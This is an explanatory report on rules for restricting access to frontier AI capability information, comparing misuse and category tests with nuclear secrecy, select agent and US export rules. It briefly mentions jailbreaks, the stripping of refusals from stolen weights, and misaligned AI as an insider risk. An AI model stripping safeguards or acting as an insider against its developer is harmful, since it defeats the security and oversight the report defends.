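# Criteria for Restricting Staff and Visitor Access to Dangerous AI Capability Information

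## What is restricted, from whom, and by which test

Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, hold information that could help someone cause serious harm or copy one of those models. Capability information is anything that reveals what a frontier model can do or gives someone those abilities: the model itself, the code and methods behind it, the results of tests for dangerous abilities, or the use of an unreleased version. Governments and developers restrict access on two grounds. They may refuse a person because they have evidence that this person or transaction would lead to harmful use, or they may refuse a whole class of people or close off a whole kind of material without requiring evidence about the individual case.

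Both grounds are older than AI, and laws on nuclear secrets, dangerous pathogens and exports rely on them. They raise a particular difficulty inside AI companies because employees, contractors and visiting researchers, unlike an outside thief, already have a login and a reason to be there.

### The information and the harm it could do

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with the weights, the model's architecture (the design that fixes how those numbers combine) and enough hardware can run the model. Researchers at RAND, a US research organisation, warned in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that someone who stole the weights would gain a "nearly unrestrained ability to abuse them". Account bans and usage monitoring run on the developer's servers, so they do not apply to a stolen copy. The copy keeps the refusals that the developer trained into the model, but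 Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that a thief can remove them with further training.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), closed models (those whose weights the developer keeps private) cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop and attract attackers ranging from amateur hackers to states. As of December 2025, there was no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights. This is only modestly reassuring, because a theft may go unnoticed when the original file stays in place, and a company that notices one has reasons not to disclose it.

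Training code and methods are harder to restrict. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a second RAND study, distinguishes their value from that of weights. Stolen weights can be used at once, whereas a stolen method helps its new owner build better models over several generations, provided they have the computing power, data and engineers to apply it. An owner without those can still sell the method to someone who has them. The study gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Someone who had obtained this method before publication would not have had a working model, but could have used it to improve every language model they went on to train. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance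 about every eight months. Yet some of the most valuable ideas are small enough to leak through an overheard phone call. Techniques applied after the main training run are also often cheap, so a small team could use them to strengthen a model that is already public.

How much secret know-how the companies hold is open to dispute. Buck and Anders, in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, guess that a job at a frontier developer is worth about as much as seeing 2.5 months into the future. Their guess is about knowledge useful for making AI safe, not knowledge useful to a rival. They argue that the companies have little "secret sauce", because models with published weights are not far behind closed ones despite being trained with less computing power and on worse data. But they concede that developers of open models probably trained them partly on the output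 of closed models, which makes the gap in methods look smaller than it is. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues allow that some methods give an advantage for weeks and others for years. If the advantage is short-lived, the benefits of a restriction have to outweigh its burden quickly.

Unreleased models are dangerous even in the hands of someone who can only type questions into them. Developers use their newest models internally for weeks or months before any release. Anthropic, for instance, had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced cyber-attack abilities, in internal use from 24 February 2026 and announced it on 7 April. Staff also work with "helpful-only" models, which lack the usual safety filters, because testers need to know what a model can do without them. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on security at AI companies, adds models that researchers fine-tuned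 to bring out dangerous abilities, and "model organisms", which they trained to misbehave in order to study the misbehaviour. A person with access to such a model gets no copy of it, and the company may log every question, but the person can use the answers the same day. Delaney and colleagues name biological weapons and large cyberattacks among the possible results, and they propose measuring the danger by how much the internal model adds to the help already available from public ones.

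Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether a model can help with harms such as making a chemical or biological weapon or attacking computer systems. The results range from a single score to full transcripts, and the harm from disclosing them depends on how detailed they are. A thief could use a score to choose which model to steal, while a transcript of a successful test may contain the hazardous answer itself. But outsiders need results to check a company's claims about safety. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) treats this as a trade-off: internal results help outside evaluators interpret their own findings, but sharing them raises the security risk, so a company that puts security first may share only a high-level account. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) suggests a place to draw the line.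 Companies and countries may have an interest in telling one another that a new system poses a global risk, but methods for drawing more dangerous abilities out of a system could be too sensitive to share.

Jailbreaks are prompts or other techniques that make a model answer requests it would otherwise refuse. Delaney and colleagues count them as adding to what an insider can do, since a working jailbreak has much the same effect as removing the filters. Any customer can use a jailbreak that works on a public model until the developer fixes the flaw. It may also be short enough to send in a message or repeat aloud, which security staff are much less likely to notice than someone copying a very large file of weights.

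### Employees, contractors and visiting researchers

An insider is someone with authorised access. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026), a paper about AI models as insiders, takes its definition from the US National Insider Threat Task Force. Under that definition, an insider may do harm "wittingly or unwittingly", so carelessness counts as well as malice. Three groups of human insiders differ in who employs them, how long they stay and what they can normally access.

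Employees work for the developer itself, usually with no end date, and tend to have the most access. Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that anyone with access to the company's code could see details of many projects unrelated to their own work, because most of the code sat in one shared repository. The Indian Express carried the report as *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*. OpenAI answered that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict controls, and that the shared one does not contain the model weights. Buck and Anders estimate that being a technical employee closes more than half of the information gap between a well-connected outsider and the chief executive.

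Contractors work for another firm or for themselves, and are hired for a task or a fixed term. They can normally access the systems their work requires, such as a test version of a model or a set of training data. The developer may know less about them than about its own employees, because another company may have hired and vetted them. Delaney and colleagues want developers to give regulators approximate numbers of employees and contractors at each level of access, with separate counts for those who can query an internal model, retrain it, or access its weights.

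Visiting researchers keep their post at a university, institute or testing organisation and stay for the length of a project, but they may see more than many employees do. OpenAI has signed agreements with four outside evaluators, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the evaluation, their staff may receive source code, training data and model checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different stages of training), and may talk with OpenAI's researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

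The boundaries between the groups are unclear. METR, an independent evaluator, had access to OpenAI's GPT-5 for three weeks before its release, but Delaney and colleagues describe this as testing by contractors. A rule written for "employees" can miss other people who have access to the same files. The developer also has less power over visitors than over employees, whom it can dismiss. It can send a visitor home, but any further discipline is up to the visitor's own institution.

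### The misuse test and the category test

A misuse test restricts access when there is evidence that a particular person or transaction is likely to lead to harmful use. The evidence might be an undeclared second employer, a run of downloads unrelated to someone's job, or a customer who hides where a product will end up. Companies hire counter-intelligence staff to find such signs. This hiring is new at frontier AI firms, according to the data firm Revelio Labs, and most salaries run from $200,000 to about $500,000, as The Straits Times reported in *Help wanted*. Part of the work is to recognise when a seemingly chance meeting at a gym is an attempt to recruit or blackmail an executive.

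The main argument for this test is that researchers who have done nothing suspicious keep their access and stay with the developer. *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (Khawam and Schnabel, 2026) defends risk-based vetting on this ground, arguing that US developers could keep recruiting the best researchers in the world and still protect national security.

Its weakness is that the evidence has to come before the harm, because a developer cannot call back a copied file. Delaney and colleagues accept that even world-class personnel security will miss some people, especially foreign agents, and the checks in ordinary use fall well short of that standard. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) rates the commercial background checks of most technology companies as insufficient against states that recruit insiders or place applicants under false identities. A search for bad intent also misses careless employees,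 who have no motive to discover. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted saw a major risk in employees who let something slip in casual conversation or in a conference talk. Publicizing the vetting methods would weaken them further, since an insider who knows the warning signs can avoid them, so Delaney and colleagues would have companies describe their vetting to regulators in a confidential annex.

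A category test restricts access to a whole class of technology, or for a whole class of people, without evidence about the individual case. Rule-makers can define the class in three ways.

- By subject. The rule covers a kind of material, whoever asks for it. A developer might forbid its staff to circulate any transcript from its biological-weapons tests.
- By role. The rule admits people whose present task requires the material and keeps out everyone else. Security staff call this need-to-know, and several AI developers apply versions of it.
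- By nationality. The rule turns on citizenship or immigration status. Under the Export Administration Regulations, the US rules on civilian technology that also has military uses, showing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country.

The export rule combines two of these, since it applies only to listed or otherwise controlled technology and only to foreign persons. The effect of a nationality restriction also depends on how it defines a foreign person. Humans First, an advocacy group, has argued that foreign nationals at AI companies could expose sensitive information. Mint's *AI national security threat* presents that argument alongside the arrest of an OpenAI engineer whom US prosecutors accuse of hiding a recorder in a conference room. He is a Saudi citizen and a lawful permanent resident of the United States. The export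 regulations do not count permanent residents as foreign persons, so a restriction that used their definition would not have affected his access.

A category test needs no evidence about the individual, so it works on a person's first day and against a spy with a spotless record. It is also easier to administer, because a clerk can check a job title or a passport without judging anyone's character. However, it restricts many harmless people and has no effect on anyone outside the class. The harm depends heavily on how the rule-makers define the class. A well-drawn role rule restricts people who can do their jobs without the material, while a nationality rule may restrict the people who are doing the work.

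Delaney and colleagues ask about an insider's means, motive and opportunity. The last two correspond roughly to the two tests, since a misuse test assesses motive and a category test removes opportunity without examining motive. Many schemes use both. For example, a company that vets everyone who handles weights selects people for the check by role, then decides who passes using evidence about each individual.

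Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that experts disagreed about whether the protection from strict security measures justified the disruption in a given organisation. Experts on both sides generally did not deny the need for security or the serious drawbacks of strict measures.

### An invented example

This example uses made-up numbers to show how the tests behave when leakers are rare. A developer has 3,000 staff with access to a piece of capability information. Three of them intend to leak it, but nobody knows which three.

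| Rule | Leakers stopped, on average | Leakers who keep access | Harmless staff affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse test | 1 | 2 | about 30 flagged |
| Bar 1,200 foreign staff, intent evenly spread | 1.2 | 1.8 | about 1,199 barred |
| Bar 1,200 foreign staff, three times as likely per head to leak | 2 | 1 | 1,198 barred |
| Limit access to the 150 who need it | 2.85 | 0.15 | about 2,847 lose access they do not need |

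Under the misuse test, security staff notice one leaker in three and wrongly flag 1% of everyone else. Among 3,000 people, three of them leakers, staff catch one leaker, assuming they notice in time, and flag about 30 harmless people. Better detection would not reduce the 30, because that number depends on the false-alarm rate and how many harmless people there are. Even if staff caught all three leakers at the same false-alarm rate, only one flagged person in eleven would be guilty. How much the 30 suffer depends on what follows a flag, which could be a short interview or the loss of a job.

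How many leakers the developer would stop by barring its 1,200 foreign staff depends almost entirely on the assumed link between nationality and intent to leak. If intent is evenly spread, the foreign staff, who make up 40% of all staff, include 40% of the leakers, or 1.2 people, and barring 1,200 employees at random would work as well. If foreign staff are three times as likely per head to leak, they account for two of the three leakers. For the bar to stop nine leakers in ten, foreign staff would have to be 13.5 times as likely to leak as their colleagues. Under each of these assumptions, nearly everyone barred is harmless, so the burden of the bar barely changes.

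Limiting the material to 150 people leaves an average of 0.15 leakers with access, or about one chance in seven that any of the three leakers still has access. This estimate assumes that 150 people are enough to do the work and that leakers are no more common among them than elsewhere. If the work requires 600 people, the average rises to 0.6. A foreign intelligence service would target the people with access, and if those 150 were ten times as likely per person to leak as everyone else, about one leaker would remain among them.

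The misuse test becomes more practical once the group is small. If it were applied to the 150 people with the same error rates, and intent were evenly spread, it would lower the average number of leakers from 0.15 to 0.10 and wrongly flag one or two people instead of 30.

The three leakers all act deliberately, but any real company would also have staff who leak by mistake, and a search for intent would catch none of those people. If carelessness is evenly spread, barring the foreign staff would keep the material from 40% of careless staff, and the limit of 150 would keep it from 95%.

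## Nuclear secrets and dangerous pathogens: restriction by listed subject

The United States has long protected nuclear weapons secrets by restricting the subject and vetting each person who needs access to it. Since the early 2000s it has treated dangerous pathogens in much the same way. But the nuclear rules apply to knowledge, so a person can break them in conversation, while the pathogen rules apply to organisms and toxins, so a scientist can read and write about anthrax without FBI approval. Training methods and evaluation results are therefore closer to nuclear secrets, and model weights are closer to pathogens.

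### Restricted Data

Congress created a category of information called Restricted Data in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which continued the secrecy of the wartime Manhattan Project. A second Act, passed in 1954, kept the category and is still in force. The definition, which the federal judge Robert Warren quoted in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), covers "all data" on three subjects:

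- the "design, manufacture, or utilization of atomic weapons";
- the production of special nuclear material, which means plutonium and enriched uranium;
- the use of that material to produce energy.

The only exception is data that the government has declassified or removed from the category. Most other government secrets are classified when an official decides that their release would do harm, but a new idea about bomb design is Restricted Data as soon as it exists. Lawyers call such information "born classified". According to the encyclopedia article *Restricted Data*, they have read the words "all data" as including information that no government agency created. On this reading, a physicist working alone at home could produce a secret that she has no right to share. The advantage is that the law protects a discovery even before officials know about it.

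Anyone who wants access has to pass two checks. The first is a security clearance. Investigators look into the person's character, associations and loyalty, and officials then decide whether access would endanger national defence and security. The Department of Energy, which now runs the system, grants two levels of clearance, L and Q. An L clearance covers only the lowest classification level of Restricted Data, and anything higher requires a Q clearance.

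The second check is need-to-know. Whoever holds the information applies it each time a cleared person asks for something, so a Q clearance does not entitle a reactor fuel specialist to see a warhead drawing.

The Department of Energy shares some Restricted Data with private companies and individuals who hold a permit, but a federal regulation, *10 CFR 725.6*, bars them from receiving Top Secret information or anything on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons.

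### An article assembled from public sources

Clearances control people who ask for access, but in 1979 the government tried to apply the Atomic Energy Act to a freelance writer who had not asked for any. Howard Morland had written an article on how a hydrogen bomb works for *The Progressive*, a magazine in Madison, Wisconsin. He said that his information was already public and that citizens needed it to form opinions about nuclear weapons. The magazine's managing editor sent the draft to the Department of Energy and asked officials to check its accuracy. They answered that a significant part of it was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite those passages. The magazine said it would publish unless a court stopped it, and the government sued the next day.

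The Act allows a court to stop anyone from disclosing Restricted Data "with reason to believe" that it will be used to injure the United States or to give a foreign nation an advantage. This test does not depend on what the person intends. Warren called the defendants' effort to inform the public "laudable" and cited no foreign contact or hidden motive. The article's contents were still enough for him to find that the defendants had reason to believe publication would do harm.

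The defendants argued that any diligent reader could find the same facts. The government replied that some of the material had never been published, and that it was also dangerous to combine ideas nobody had presented together. The physicist Hans Bethe, whose own article on the hydrogen bomb was among the sources cited for the defence, supported the government and swore that the design in the draft was not in the public literature.

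Warren agreed that the draft contained vital concepts that he could not find in public sources. He added that choosing and combining public facts takes skill. His example was G. I. Taylor, who calculated the power of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine.

Warren did not think that the article would enable someone to build a hydrogen bomb in a basement, which would require a large industrial base and many skilled people. But he thought it could save a medium-sized country time. In the late 1930s, French physicists had not fully accounted for the further fissions that neutrons from one fission can cause, and no nuclear physicist noticed for about a year. Once someone supplies a missing idea of that kind, the rest may follow easily. Warren also considered that a court could later correct a wrongful ban, but nobody could reverse a nuclear war. He offered the parties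 mediation, which did not go ahead, and in March 1979 he issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary ban pending a full trial.

The ban applied to the magazine and its staff, but other people could still look for the same information. The *Milwaukee Sentinel* sent a reporter to search public libraries. Erwin Knoll, the magazine's editor, told the radio network MPR (1979) that he could not confirm or deny what others had published, which made it hard to explain the case in public.

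In September 1979 another Madison newspaper, the *Press Connection*, printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who studied bomb design in his spare time. The letter contained much of the information in Morland's draft. The government dropped its case the next day, and *The Progressive* published the article in its November issue, six months later than planned. No appeal court decided whether the government may bar publication by a private person who works from public sources. Warren's preliminary ruling therefore gives little guidance on whether courts would uphold a similar law against an AI researcher who independently rediscovered a secret training method.

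### The select agent rules

A select agent is a pathogen or toxin that the US government lists because it could pose a severe threat to people, animals or plants. The U.S. Code's *Enhanced control of dangerous biological agents and toxins* requires officials who draw up the human health part of the list to consider how badly an agent affects people, how contagious it is, how it spreads, and whether treatments and vaccines exist. They review the list every two years. The latest changes, published in the Federal Register's *Agricultural Bioterrorism Protection Act of 2002; Biennial Review and Republication* (2024), took effect in January 2025.

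Ebola virus, smallpox virus, the anthrax bacterium and the poison ricin are select agents. Scientists can alter an organism, so the law must also define when an altered version still counts as a select agent. Congress created a separate, stricter offence for smallpox, which includes any derivative of the main form of the virus that keeps more than 85% of the gene sequence. Laboratories can also ask officials to exempt a weakened strain.

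An institution must register before it can hold a select agent. It lists the rooms, agents, people and planned work, and inspectors check the site before approval. The institution must also determine that each person has a legitimate need to handle the agent, and send that person's name to the government. These rules apply to anyone with access, including visiting researchers as well as employees. A person's current FBI assessment can support approvals at several institutions.

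The government then checks whether the applicant is a "restricted person". The U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure* sets out nine classes of people who may not possess a select agent:

- people under indictment for a crime that carries more than a year in prison;
- people with a conviction for such a crime;
- fugitives from justice;
- unlawful users of controlled drugs;
- foreign citizens who are in the United States unlawfully;
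- people whom an authority has judged mentally "defective", in the wording of the law, or committed to a mental institution;
- citizens of countries that the US government has designated as repeated supporters of terrorism, unless they are US permanent residents, and anyone acting for the government of such a country;
- people with a dishonourable discharge from the US armed forces;
- members of terrorist organisations and people acting for them.

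Most of these criteria test whether a person belongs to a category. A drug conviction or a dishonourable discharge is weak evidence of whether someone would release a pathogen. Nationality matters, but much less than under the export rules, since most foreign citizens lawfully in the country remain eligible.

The law adds a misuse test for people outside the nine classes. If a law enforcement or intelligence agency reasonably suspects someone of a terrorist crime, knowing involvement with a violent organisation or being a foreign agent, health officials may limit or refuse access after consulting the Attorney General. By contrast, they must refuse a restricted person. In both cases, the applicant can ask for a review.

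The FBI carries out the check, called a security risk assessment. A first-time applicant sends in a form, a photograph and two fingerprint cards, and the FBI's Bioterrorism Risk Assessment Group searches electronic records. Applicants need approval before they get access, and it lasts three years. In a 2005 review, the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General credited the programme with a "clear standard for access". Such a standard is easy to apply consistently, but the check can only find problems that someone has already recorded.

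Access to the most dangerous agents, known as Tier 1, requires more than a records check. These agents include anthrax, Ebola virus and smallpox virus, and about half of registered institutions are permitted to work with at least one agent in the tier. The extra requirements followed a 2010 executive order, reproduced in the U.S. Code, that called for security to match each agent's risk without needlessly obstructing legitimate work. The institution itself must judge a person's suitability before granting access and continue to monitor it afterwards. It must also have a procedure for staff to report problems that could affect their own reliability or a colleague's. This procedure is the check most likely to detect a change in behaviour that has left no official record.

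### How many people the checks refuse

At the end of 2024, 8,902 people had approval to handle select agents, according to the latest annual report of the Federal Select Agent Program, which runs the system. The programme granted 4,210 approvals during the year, including renewals. The FBI identified 18 restricted persons, roughly one for every 234 approvals. Four appealed and lost. Annual refusals had ranged from 10 to 30 since 2015.

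Of the 18, seven were in the country unlawfully and six had a serious criminal conviction. Three were unlawful drug users, one was under indictment and one was in the mental health category. Nobody was refused for belonging to a terrorist organisation, acting for a hostile government or holding a disqualifying nationality.

People who expect to fail the checks may never apply, and employers may turn some away before sending their names to the FBI. The checks may therefore be useful even though they found no terrorists, but the figures are not evidence that they stopped 18 attacks. The published reasons cover only the nine fixed classes, so they do not show how often officials refused someone on suspicion. The checks exclude few of the people who reach them, and the paperwork and waiting fall mainly on the thousands who pass.

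### What the anthrax letters show about vetting

In the autumn of 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to news organisations and two US senators. Five people died and 17 fell ill. *Justice Department and FBI Announce Formal Conclusion of Investigation*, released in February 2010, reported the FBI's conclusion that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the US Army's infectious disease laboratory in Maryland, had acted alone. Ivins had killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the evidence.

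The attacks came before the current checks, since Congress created the restricted-person offence on 26 October 2001 and the select agent programme began in 2003. If the FBI was right about Ivins, only the later suitability checks among the present rules would have had much chance of stopping him. Anthrax is on the list, but he worked on anthrax vaccines and had a legitimate need for it. He was an approved government scientist and continued to work at the laboratory for years after the FBI assessments began, which suggests that a records check found nothing to disqualify him. The suitability checks depend on colleagues noticing something and reporting it.

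The *Amerithrax Documents* released by the Department of Justice include a chart of the hours Ivins spent in the laboratory at night. Investigators looking back after the attacks treated the pattern as evidence against him, but a supervisor who noticed it beforehand might have seen only a scientist working late.

The case against Ivins depended partly on a flask of spores, labelled RMR-1029, that he had created and maintained. The spores in the letters included several genetic variants. The FBI tested anthrax samples from laboratories for those variants, and the flask contained all the ones it tested for. The department's summary, quoted in the Harvard National Security Journal's *FBI Closes Amerithrax Investigation* (2010), said investigators had "conclusively determined" that the flask was the source.

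A committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, disagreed in 2011, finding the genetic results consistent with that conclusion but not proof of it. It warned that the FBI could not reliably quantify the strength of the match. The FBI also believed that a sample Ivins had given to investigators had not come from the flask, contrary to his claim, but the committee considered the genetic evidence for this weaker than the Department of Justice had said. The FBI and the department replied that their case had never depended on the science alone.

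Even a perfect match would have identified only the flask, since other scientists had access to it. Investigators said they had ruled those people out. They had earlier suspected another scientist, Steven Hatfill, and the Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) explains why they eliminated him. He had spent years under public suspicion before that, which is the kind of harm a misuse test does when it picks out the wrong person.

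The case is strong evidence about the limits of vetting only for people who accept the FBI's conclusion, which implies that an attacker can have a real need for a dangerous material and an acceptable record. If the FBI was wrong, nobody knows who sent the letters or whether that person would have passed the checks.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

Laboratories can count their stocks of pathogens, and they need approval before moving a select agent to another institution. In 2024 they reported nine losses and no thefts to the Federal Select Agent Program. One laboratory recovered the missing material, and the other eight cases involved errors or gaps in record-keeping. A count can miss a theft, because someone could take a trace of a living organism and grow more. But a stock check at an AI company would reveal even less, since copying model weights leaves the original in place. The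 company has to rely on records of who opened or moved the file, which help only if someone examines them in time.

Nuclear secrecy had the advantage that the government largely controlled the work from the start. The Manhattan Project and its successors chose the scientists, paid for the research and could clear people before they learned or discovered anything secret. Private companies have created much of today's AI capability information, and they build on basic research that universities publish freely. A rule that made AI methods secret from birth would apply to many people who had never agreed to government secrecy. It would also raise the constitutional question that the *Progressive* case left open.

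Someone who obtains a leaked bomb design still has the hardest work to do. Warren considered industrial capacity indispensable to building a bomb, and governments can also guard plutonium and enriched uranium. Stolen model weights, however, are ready to run on suitable hardware. The pathogen rules are therefore the better guide for weights, because they restrict possession of something that is already dangerous.

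Those rules depend on knowing what to list. Biologists can name smallpox and measure how closely an altered virus resembles it, but a developer may not know what a new model can do until staff have trained and tested it, which requires access. Further training can then change its abilities. A review every two years would also be far too slow. Anthropic's staff were using Claude Mythos Preview weeks before its announcement, so a government list would have had to cover the model before the public knew it existed.

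The FBI check would also be hard to copy. A private employer cannot search the same law enforcement and intelligence records, so AI developers would need government help to vet their staff this way.

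## The US deemed export rule and its application to AI developers

The pathogen rules start from a list of dangerous organisms and then check each person's record. US export rules also start from a list, but they mainly check the person's nationality. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Under the EAR, an engineer in San Francisco can export technology to India without sending it abroad, by explaining it to an Indian colleague in the same office.

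The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016) counts the release of technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States as an export to that person's country. Lawyers call this a deemed export. The agency's *Deemed Export FAQs* justify the rule on the ground that working side by side in a laboratory or factory is the most effective way to pass on technical know-how. Under the rule, a developer may employ any foreign citizen who has the right to work, but it may need a licence before that person sees particular material. The rule applies equally to employees, contractors and visitors because it depends on who receives the technology, not on who pays them.

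### Applying the rule step by step

A compliance officer first has to establish whether the EAR apply. They cover most unpublished technology that is in the United States or originated there. They don't cover published material, so a developer may freely share a method from a public paper or the weights of a model that anyone can download. They also don't cover the results of fundamental research, meaning research that scientists intend to publish. Other agencies control some subjects, such as arms (the State Department) and the production of special nuclear material (the Department of Energy). A frontier developer's private training code, internal evaluation results and closed weights are normally subject to the EAR.

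The officer then looks for the item on the Commerce Control List. Each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). In ECCN 4E091, the 4 stands for computers and the E for technology. Each entry also gives the reasons for the control, and a chart shows which countries exports need a licence for under each reason. An item that is subject to the EAR but matches no entry is labelled EAR99. It can go to most countries without a licence, so an employer can show it to most foreign staff. Much of an AI developer's training code is likely to be EAR99, even if it would be valuable to a rival.

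The deemed export rule applies only to technology and source code. Technology means information necessary to develop, produce, use or repair an item. Source code is the version of a program that people write and read. The rule does not cover object code, the version that a computer runs, so a foreign employee may run a compiled program without triggering the rule. Someone who types questions into a model is in a similar position because they see neither the weights nor the source code. Whether the model's answers count as technology is a separate question.

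A deemed export also requires a "release". Under section 734.15 of the EAR, a release happens when a foreign person inspects something in a way that reveals the technology or source code, or when people exchange it in speech or writing, so a lunchtime conversation can be an export. BIS used to treat technology as released once it was available for a foreign national to inspect, but the current definition requires the inspection to reveal it. Under that wording, logging in to a shared folder is not a release until the person opens the file. An employer that relies on this distinction needs records of who opened what. Sharing a password can also require a licence if the person sharing it knows that it will lead to an unlicensed release.

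The next step is to find out whether the recipient is a foreign person. The term excludes US citizens, lawful permanent residents (green-card holders), and those refugees and people with asylum who meet the conditions of US immigration law. Everyone else is a foreign person, including students, tourists and engineers on temporary work visas.

Under the deemed export rule, a foreign person's country is the one where they most recently became a citizen or permanent resident. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gives the example of an Indian citizen who becomes a permanent resident of the United Kingdom and then comes to the United States. That person counts as British. If someone's status is unclear, for instance because of signs that they are involved with a nuclear or missile programme, BIS can examine their family, professional, financial and employment ties to decide which country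 counts.

A developer with an office in London has to follow a parallel rule for releases abroad. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.20 Activities that are not deemed reexports*, an office authorised to hold the technology may share it with a colleague from a third country if it knows the EAR would allow an export to that colleague's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence.

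If the listed technology requires a licence for the person's country, the officer checks for a licence exception, which is a standing permission with its own conditions. Khawam and Schnabel note that exceptions let employers release certain controlled technology to citizens of partner countries, but no comparable exception covers citizens of China. Without an exception, the employer has to apply to BIS for a licence and keep the person away from the controlled work until BIS decides.

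Each application covers one person. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) asks for the tasks and technical skills involved in each of the person's past jobs, and the dates, rank and activities of any military service. The employer may also explain why the person's skills are unusual. BIS's stated policy is to approve applications that meet certain conditions, and it can attach safeguards to the licence. Nationality and the control list therefore determine whether an application is needed, but the person's history helps decide the result.

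### Knowledge, red flags and is-informed letters

The EAR also contain end-use controls, which come closer to a misuse test. They require a licence for an item, often even an unlisted one, if the exporter knows it is headed for a named harmful use or user. Most of them are in part 744, reproduced in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Control Policy* (2024). The section on chemical and biological weapons, for example, covers anything subject to the EAR that the exporter knows someone will use, anywhere in the world, to design, make or stockpile such a weapon. No licence exception applies, and BIS refuses a licence if the export would materially contribute to a weapon.

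In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Frequently Asked Questions* on military end uses, "knowledge" includes both certainty and "awareness of a high probability" that a fact exists or will come about. The agency can infer this awareness from evidence that someone consciously disregarded what they knew or deliberately avoided finding out. A laboratory head who avoids asking where a visitor sends their notes may therefore have knowledge in the legal sense.

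BIS discusses a case much like that of a visiting researcher. A company sells to a university department that does civil research, but the company knows that other departments work for the military. The seller has to consider that military work along with what it knows about the department and the individual, but BIS does not treat it as automatic proof that the buyer is a military user. This takes judgement, so two careful employers could reach different answers on the same facts.

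BIS also publishes a list of "red flags" that require an exporter to investigate before going ahead. They include a buyer who will not say what a product is for, a product that does not suit the buyer's business, an offer to pay cash for something expensive, and a buyer who turns down routine installation or training. The exporter may proceed if it finds an innocent explanation. Telling staff not to ask such questions does not protect the exporter from liability, because BIS treats deliberate ignorance as knowledge.

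These signs come from the sale of goods, and few apply to a colleague who wants to read a file. An employer has to work out its own equivalents, such as a request unrelated to the person's project or a concealed position at another institution. Either may have an innocent explanation.

Even if an exporter has noticed nothing, BIS can send it a written notice, known as an is-informed letter, saying that it needs a licence for specified transactions. For most weapons uses, BIS has to find an "unacceptable risk" that the item will go to the prohibited use. The official who runs export administration, or someone acting at that official's direction, gives the notice. If there is no time to write, an oral notice takes effect first and a signed letter follows within two working days. The company must stop even a shipment already on its way. Companies that receive no letter still have to apply for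 a licence if they have knowledge of a prohibited use themselves.

A BIS letter may rest on intelligence that the company never sees. This makes the letter useful against a hidden recruiter or a front company, but it also makes the decision hard for the company to check. Although the power belongs to the end-use controls, BIS can use it very broadly. In June 2026, it told Anthropic that two models needed a licence for every foreign person, including staff inside the United States.

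### Which end-use controls apply to staff

The EAR offer a misuse test for employees only if "export" in part 744 includes a deemed export. The definition in section 734.13 includes it, and most of part 744 uses the word without qualification. Section 744.8, on people under US sanctions, mentions deemed exports as transactions it is meant to cover. When BIS wanted to leave deemed exports out of its February 2022 restrictions on exports to Russia, it excluded them expressly. The most natural reading is therefore that an end-use control applies to releases inside the United States unless its wording or subject rules them out.

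| Section of the EAR | What triggers it | Does it apply to foreign staff in the United States? |
|---|---|---|
| 744.2, nuclear uses | Knowledge that an item will serve a listed nuclear activity | Yes, on the wording, but not for citizens of certain exempt countries |
| 744.3, missiles and drones | Knowledge of a prohibited missile or drone use | Yes, on the wording |
| 744.4, chemical and biological weapons | Knowledge of use in such weapons anywhere | Yes, on the wording |
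| 744.5, nuclear propulsion at sea | Knowledge that technology is for a foreign project | Yes, on the wording |
| 744.6, acts of "US persons" | Support for weapons or military intelligence abroad | Yes, but it restricts what people do, not what they see |
| 744.7, foreign ships and aircraft | Items for use by a foreign ship or aircraft | Rarely relevant |
| 744.8, sanctioned people | A person under specified sanctions is a party | Yes, it mentions deemed exports |
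| 744.9, certain cameras | Knowledge of a military user or use | No, it covers only physical goods |
| 744.11 and 744.16, Entity List | A listed organisation is a party | Yes, if the person still works for that organisation |
| 744.15, Unverified List | A party whose identity or conduct BIS could not verify | Yes, on the wording, but it requires a signed statement, not a licence |
| 744.17, microprocessors | Knowledge of a military user or use | Possibly, for chip technology |
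| 744.21, military uses and users | Knowledge of a military user or use | Unclear |
| 744.22, military intelligence | Knowledge that any item is for military intelligence | Yes, on the wording |
| 744.23, supercomputers and chip-making | Knowledge of specified uses, mainly in China | Rarely relevant to model information |

Section 744.21 is unclear because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) describes an end user as "the person abroad" who receives and ultimately uses an item, which does not fit an engineer in California. The section could still apply if the employer knew that the engineer would pass the technology to an army abroad. For China, the section also covers only items on its own short list, so unlisted training code falls outside its general prohibition, although BIS can extend the license requirement to any item by letter.

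The Entity List names organisations that BIS has reasonable cause to believe are acting against US national security or foreign policy interests, or pose a significant risk of doing so. BIS must base each listing on "specific and articulable facts". In one BIS example, a company hires an Indian engineer who has left a listed Indian organisation after three years there. The company needs a licence only for technology that would need one for export to India. In another, a manager on sabbatical from a listed organisation still works for it, so anything the manager learns counts as a transfer to that employer. The host needs a licence even for technology that it could show any other Indian citizen without one.

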